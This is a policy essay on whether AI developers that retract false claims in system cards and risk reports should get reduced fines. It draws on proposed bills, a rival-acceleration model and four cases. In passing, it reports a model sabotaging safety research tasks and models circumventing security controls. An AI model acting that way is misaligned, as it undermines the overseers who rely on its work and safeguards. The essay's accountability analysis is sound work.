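Some cases would still be hard to classify. Google had committed to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. After a February 2026 update, its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further ones. If Google conceded that the old evaluations did not apply, it would be withdrawing a factual claim and might also be admitting a broken promise. Leniency should cover the withdrawn claim but not any broken promise.

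### Why the reward needs a cap

A developer that retracts its claim that a model gives "no meaningful help with weapons" warns people about a danger, but it may also reveal to rivals that the model is more advanced than they thought. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger and a rival that then decides whether to speed up its research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival takes this into account when it judges how advanced the laboratory is, and under many conditions it speeds up after only some of the warnings.

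Under those conditions, a larger reward makes warnings more common and makes each one more likely to cause the rival to speed up. If the laboratory's total benefit from warning doubles, both effects double, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt everyone, it will warn when doing so lowers the overall risk. A reward may lead it to warn even when its rival's reaction adds more risk than the warning removes. Ding finds that some reward can still reduce accidents if the laboratory itself would lose little from an accident, but that the reward should be capped.

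The theoretical model is not based on data, and it matters much less when a developer retracts a claim about a faulty filter, which tells rivals little about how capable the developer's AI system is. Still, it is a reason to do no more than waive a fine. A developer that could earn a bonus for retracting might publish alarming notices that provoke competitors more than they protect anyone.

### What others have proposed

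Brundage and colleagues come close to describing leniency for developers in the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines safe harbor provisions as conditional protections for organisations that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. But the safe harbors they recommend are for auditors and researchers. They think the case for shielding developers is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. A false system card differs from such misuse because the developer wrote it.

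Others have proposed incentives for reporting incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting systems may work better when combined with safe harbors or other incentives. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would expand the European duty to report serious incidents so that it covers incidents of every type, with clear triggers and a safe harbor to encourage disclosure. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes liability protection for good-faith reports in India's telecoms industry, and access to anonymised data from across the industry.

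Incentives matter here because the legal duties are narrow. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of misbehaving AI agents, found that nearly every incident it examined appeared to fall outside California's definition. Developers could therefore largely choose whether to disclose these incidents.

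A retraction rule could borrow exclusions from the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they keep their model cards current. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue under state law over fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer that missed the 30-day deadline for an update would lose its immunity only if the delay caused harm.

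The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress from Representative Jay Obernolte, would ban frontier developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they publish with new models. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count as another violation. But the ban would not cover the careless developer in the example above, which never checked its grader and so doesn't know that its claim is false.

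The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed outside organisation to assess how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. If that organisation decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. The bill's penalty for inaccurate statements includes no reduction for a developer that comes forward first.

### An illustrative rule

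The rule below combines these ideas with the conditions that environmental and criminal enforcers already use. It is an illustration, not an official proposal, and its numbers are debatable.

**Which claims qualify.** The rule covers factual statements in system cards, risk reports and launch posts if the statements were wrong or unsupported by the evidence when published. The error must be large enough to affect what a reasonable customer, auditor or regulator would decide. New estimates, changed promises and incident reports do not qualify.

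To prove it took care, the developer must have a record, dated before publication, of how it checked the claim. For a test result, staff might have graded a random sample of answers by hand. For a safeguard, they might have listed every route people use to reach the model and confirmed that the safeguard worked on each.

Once any employee has reasonable grounds to doubt a safety claim, the developer has seven days to warn readers that the claim is under review and 30 days to publish a full notice. An auditor can extend the 30-day deadline if rerunning a test takes longer. The developer loses its leniency if it repeats the claim, or relies on it to launch a model, before warning readers.

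In the retraction notice, the developer quotes the original claim, explains what was wrong with it, states who found the error and when, and lists other claims that depend on the same test. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, proposes that AI incident reports state whether an independent monitor confirmed the fix. Once the developer has repaired its test, a retraction notice could likewise state whether an independent monitor confirmed the repair.

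The notice should appear at the top of the original document, and the developer should send it directly to business customers. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows why placement matters. The card disclosed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but the reviewers thought Anthropic had reported this without emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline.

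The developer may leave out details that would help an attacker, but an auditor should see them and decide whether the omission is justified. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had its own model review the August risk report, and the review included the objection that the company had redacted an entire incident when it could have published a less detailed account.

**Version history.** Every version stays online at a fixed address, with its date and a list of changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already has a dated change log that explains some changes. In a 9 September entry, for example, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment tests and warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

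A developer that meets these conditions before any outsider raises the problem pays no punitive fine. If an outsider has raised it privately but nobody has published it, the regulator halves the fine. Once someone has published it, the developer pays the full fine.

A developer that retracts a false claim must still give up what it earned from the claim and compensate anyone it harmed. Investors and customers can still sue. A developer that knew its claim was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, gets no leniency.

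The regulator would struggle to work out how much a false claim had earned, since a customer rarely signs a contract because of one sentence. It would probably need a rough formula, such as a share of the revenue from customers that had asked about the safeguard. Under the proof-of-care condition, a developer that skipped its check can't get leniency, so it has no extra reason to confess. Auditors or employees would have to expose its errors.

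An auditor establishes the dates and examines the record of the check, and the regulator that could impose the fine decides whether to waive it. The developer should have no part in this decision. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees meant to represent the agency's interests reported undue pressure from management.

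Outside reviewers can do this work if they have access. METR used non-public material to judge whether Anthropic's February report supported one of its ratings. But Hochberg points out that no existing body appears to have both the access and authority to receive reports of every type of incident from every developer. Until one does, an attorney general could publish the rule as a policy on when to seek a fine, much as the Justice Department has done for corporate crime. Such a policy would not bind other states or private plaintiffs.

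### Four cases under the rule

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 re-rating | No reduction | A genuine correction, but it came about four months after the gap closed |
| OpenAI's Astra launch figures | No reduction | Unannounced changes, exposed by a journalist |
| Anthropic's July disclosures | Outside the rule, though a retraction in September might qualify | The disclosures reported incidents; the September assessment withdrew a claim about them |
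| OpenAI's wiki incident | No reduction | Outside researchers published first, and OpenAI withdrew no claim |

The result for the re-rating is uncomfortable because the re-rating is the most serious correction in the report and Anthropic volunteered it. A regulator that gave the company nothing could discourage the next developer from volunteering a correction. But the rule would have given Anthropic a reason to put a short warning on the February report as soon as it found the problem. The proof-of-care condition might even have prevented the error. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and a list of every route to the model would have included those platforms.

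A few dated lines under the table of Astra figures would have met the notice requirement. OpenAI added dated explanations to the model's system card six days after the launch, so it could have done the same for the launch post. It told Forlini that it had taken the post down for reasons that it could not disclose but that were unrelated to the figures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the changes mostly favoured Astra. That is a reason to make developers explain each change when they make it, though it does not prove bad faith.

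Anthropic's September retraction might qualify, depending on how staff had checked the July post's description of the incidents as closer to an operational failure, and when they first doubted it. To qualify, Anthropic would also have had to put a notice on the July post. The company blamed haste for the overconfident statement, so it might have struggled to prove that it had taken care.

The wiki incident is the easiest to judge, because OpenAI had reportedly stayed silent for weeks. Even if OpenAI had already sent the European Commission a confidential report, the people who relied on its public statements about oversight would not have seen it.

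Anthropic's April correction about its monitoring tests comes closer to qualifying, because it was specific and came within days. To earn full leniency, the company would still have to show how it had checked the original sentence.

### Too soft or too dangerous?

Critics of the industry could object that developers face hardly any penalty that a rule could forgive. Gallagher argues that companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, and that a maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter them. She cites reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

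A harsher critic would reject leniency altogether. In comments on a proposed framework for testing frontier models, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would give the framework's other duties their force, with no blanket safe harbor. The illustrative rule is compatible with that view because it reduces only the punitive fine and leaves injured people's claims intact.

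Gallagher raises the more difficult objection that even good audits achieve little if the standards lack substance. She writes that Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed voluntary policy. Companies could similarly respond to a retraction rule by making vaguer claims. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Gallagher cites, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards. He may be right, but then someone other than lawmakers has to decide how specific a claim must be.

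Fines may also be a small part of what a developer loses by admitting that a model is dangerous. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But if a retraction would trigger a pause, waiving a $1 million fine would not be nearly enough to offset the developer's reason to stay silent.

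Developers have the opposite complaint, that every notice would invite a lawsuit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, warns that companies hide what they learn from failures so as not to create evidence of negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance. The illustrative rule would require the records that a plaintiff wants: what the company checked, who noticed the fault and when, and a signed explanation of what went wrong. A developer that skipped part of its check might be safer in court without those records.

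The same study recommends letting companies report incidents voluntarily and anonymously, so that reporting becomes the "path of least resistance". Anonymity doesn't help with retractions, which have to name the developer. Barring the notice as evidence in court wouldn't necessarily prevent lawsuits either, as the experience with doctors' apologies suggests.

It might help more to require every developer to publish retractions, so that those who do are not singled out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI wants a similar legal duty to give written notice when a model circumvents security controls. OpenAI had just disclosed several such incidents, and a national rule would require its rivals to disclose theirs.

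The critics and the developers can both be right, because American fines are small but private lawsuits may cost developers more. To protect developers from that larger cost, lawmakers would have to limit the lawsuits, and people who relied on the false claim would then bear more of their own losses.
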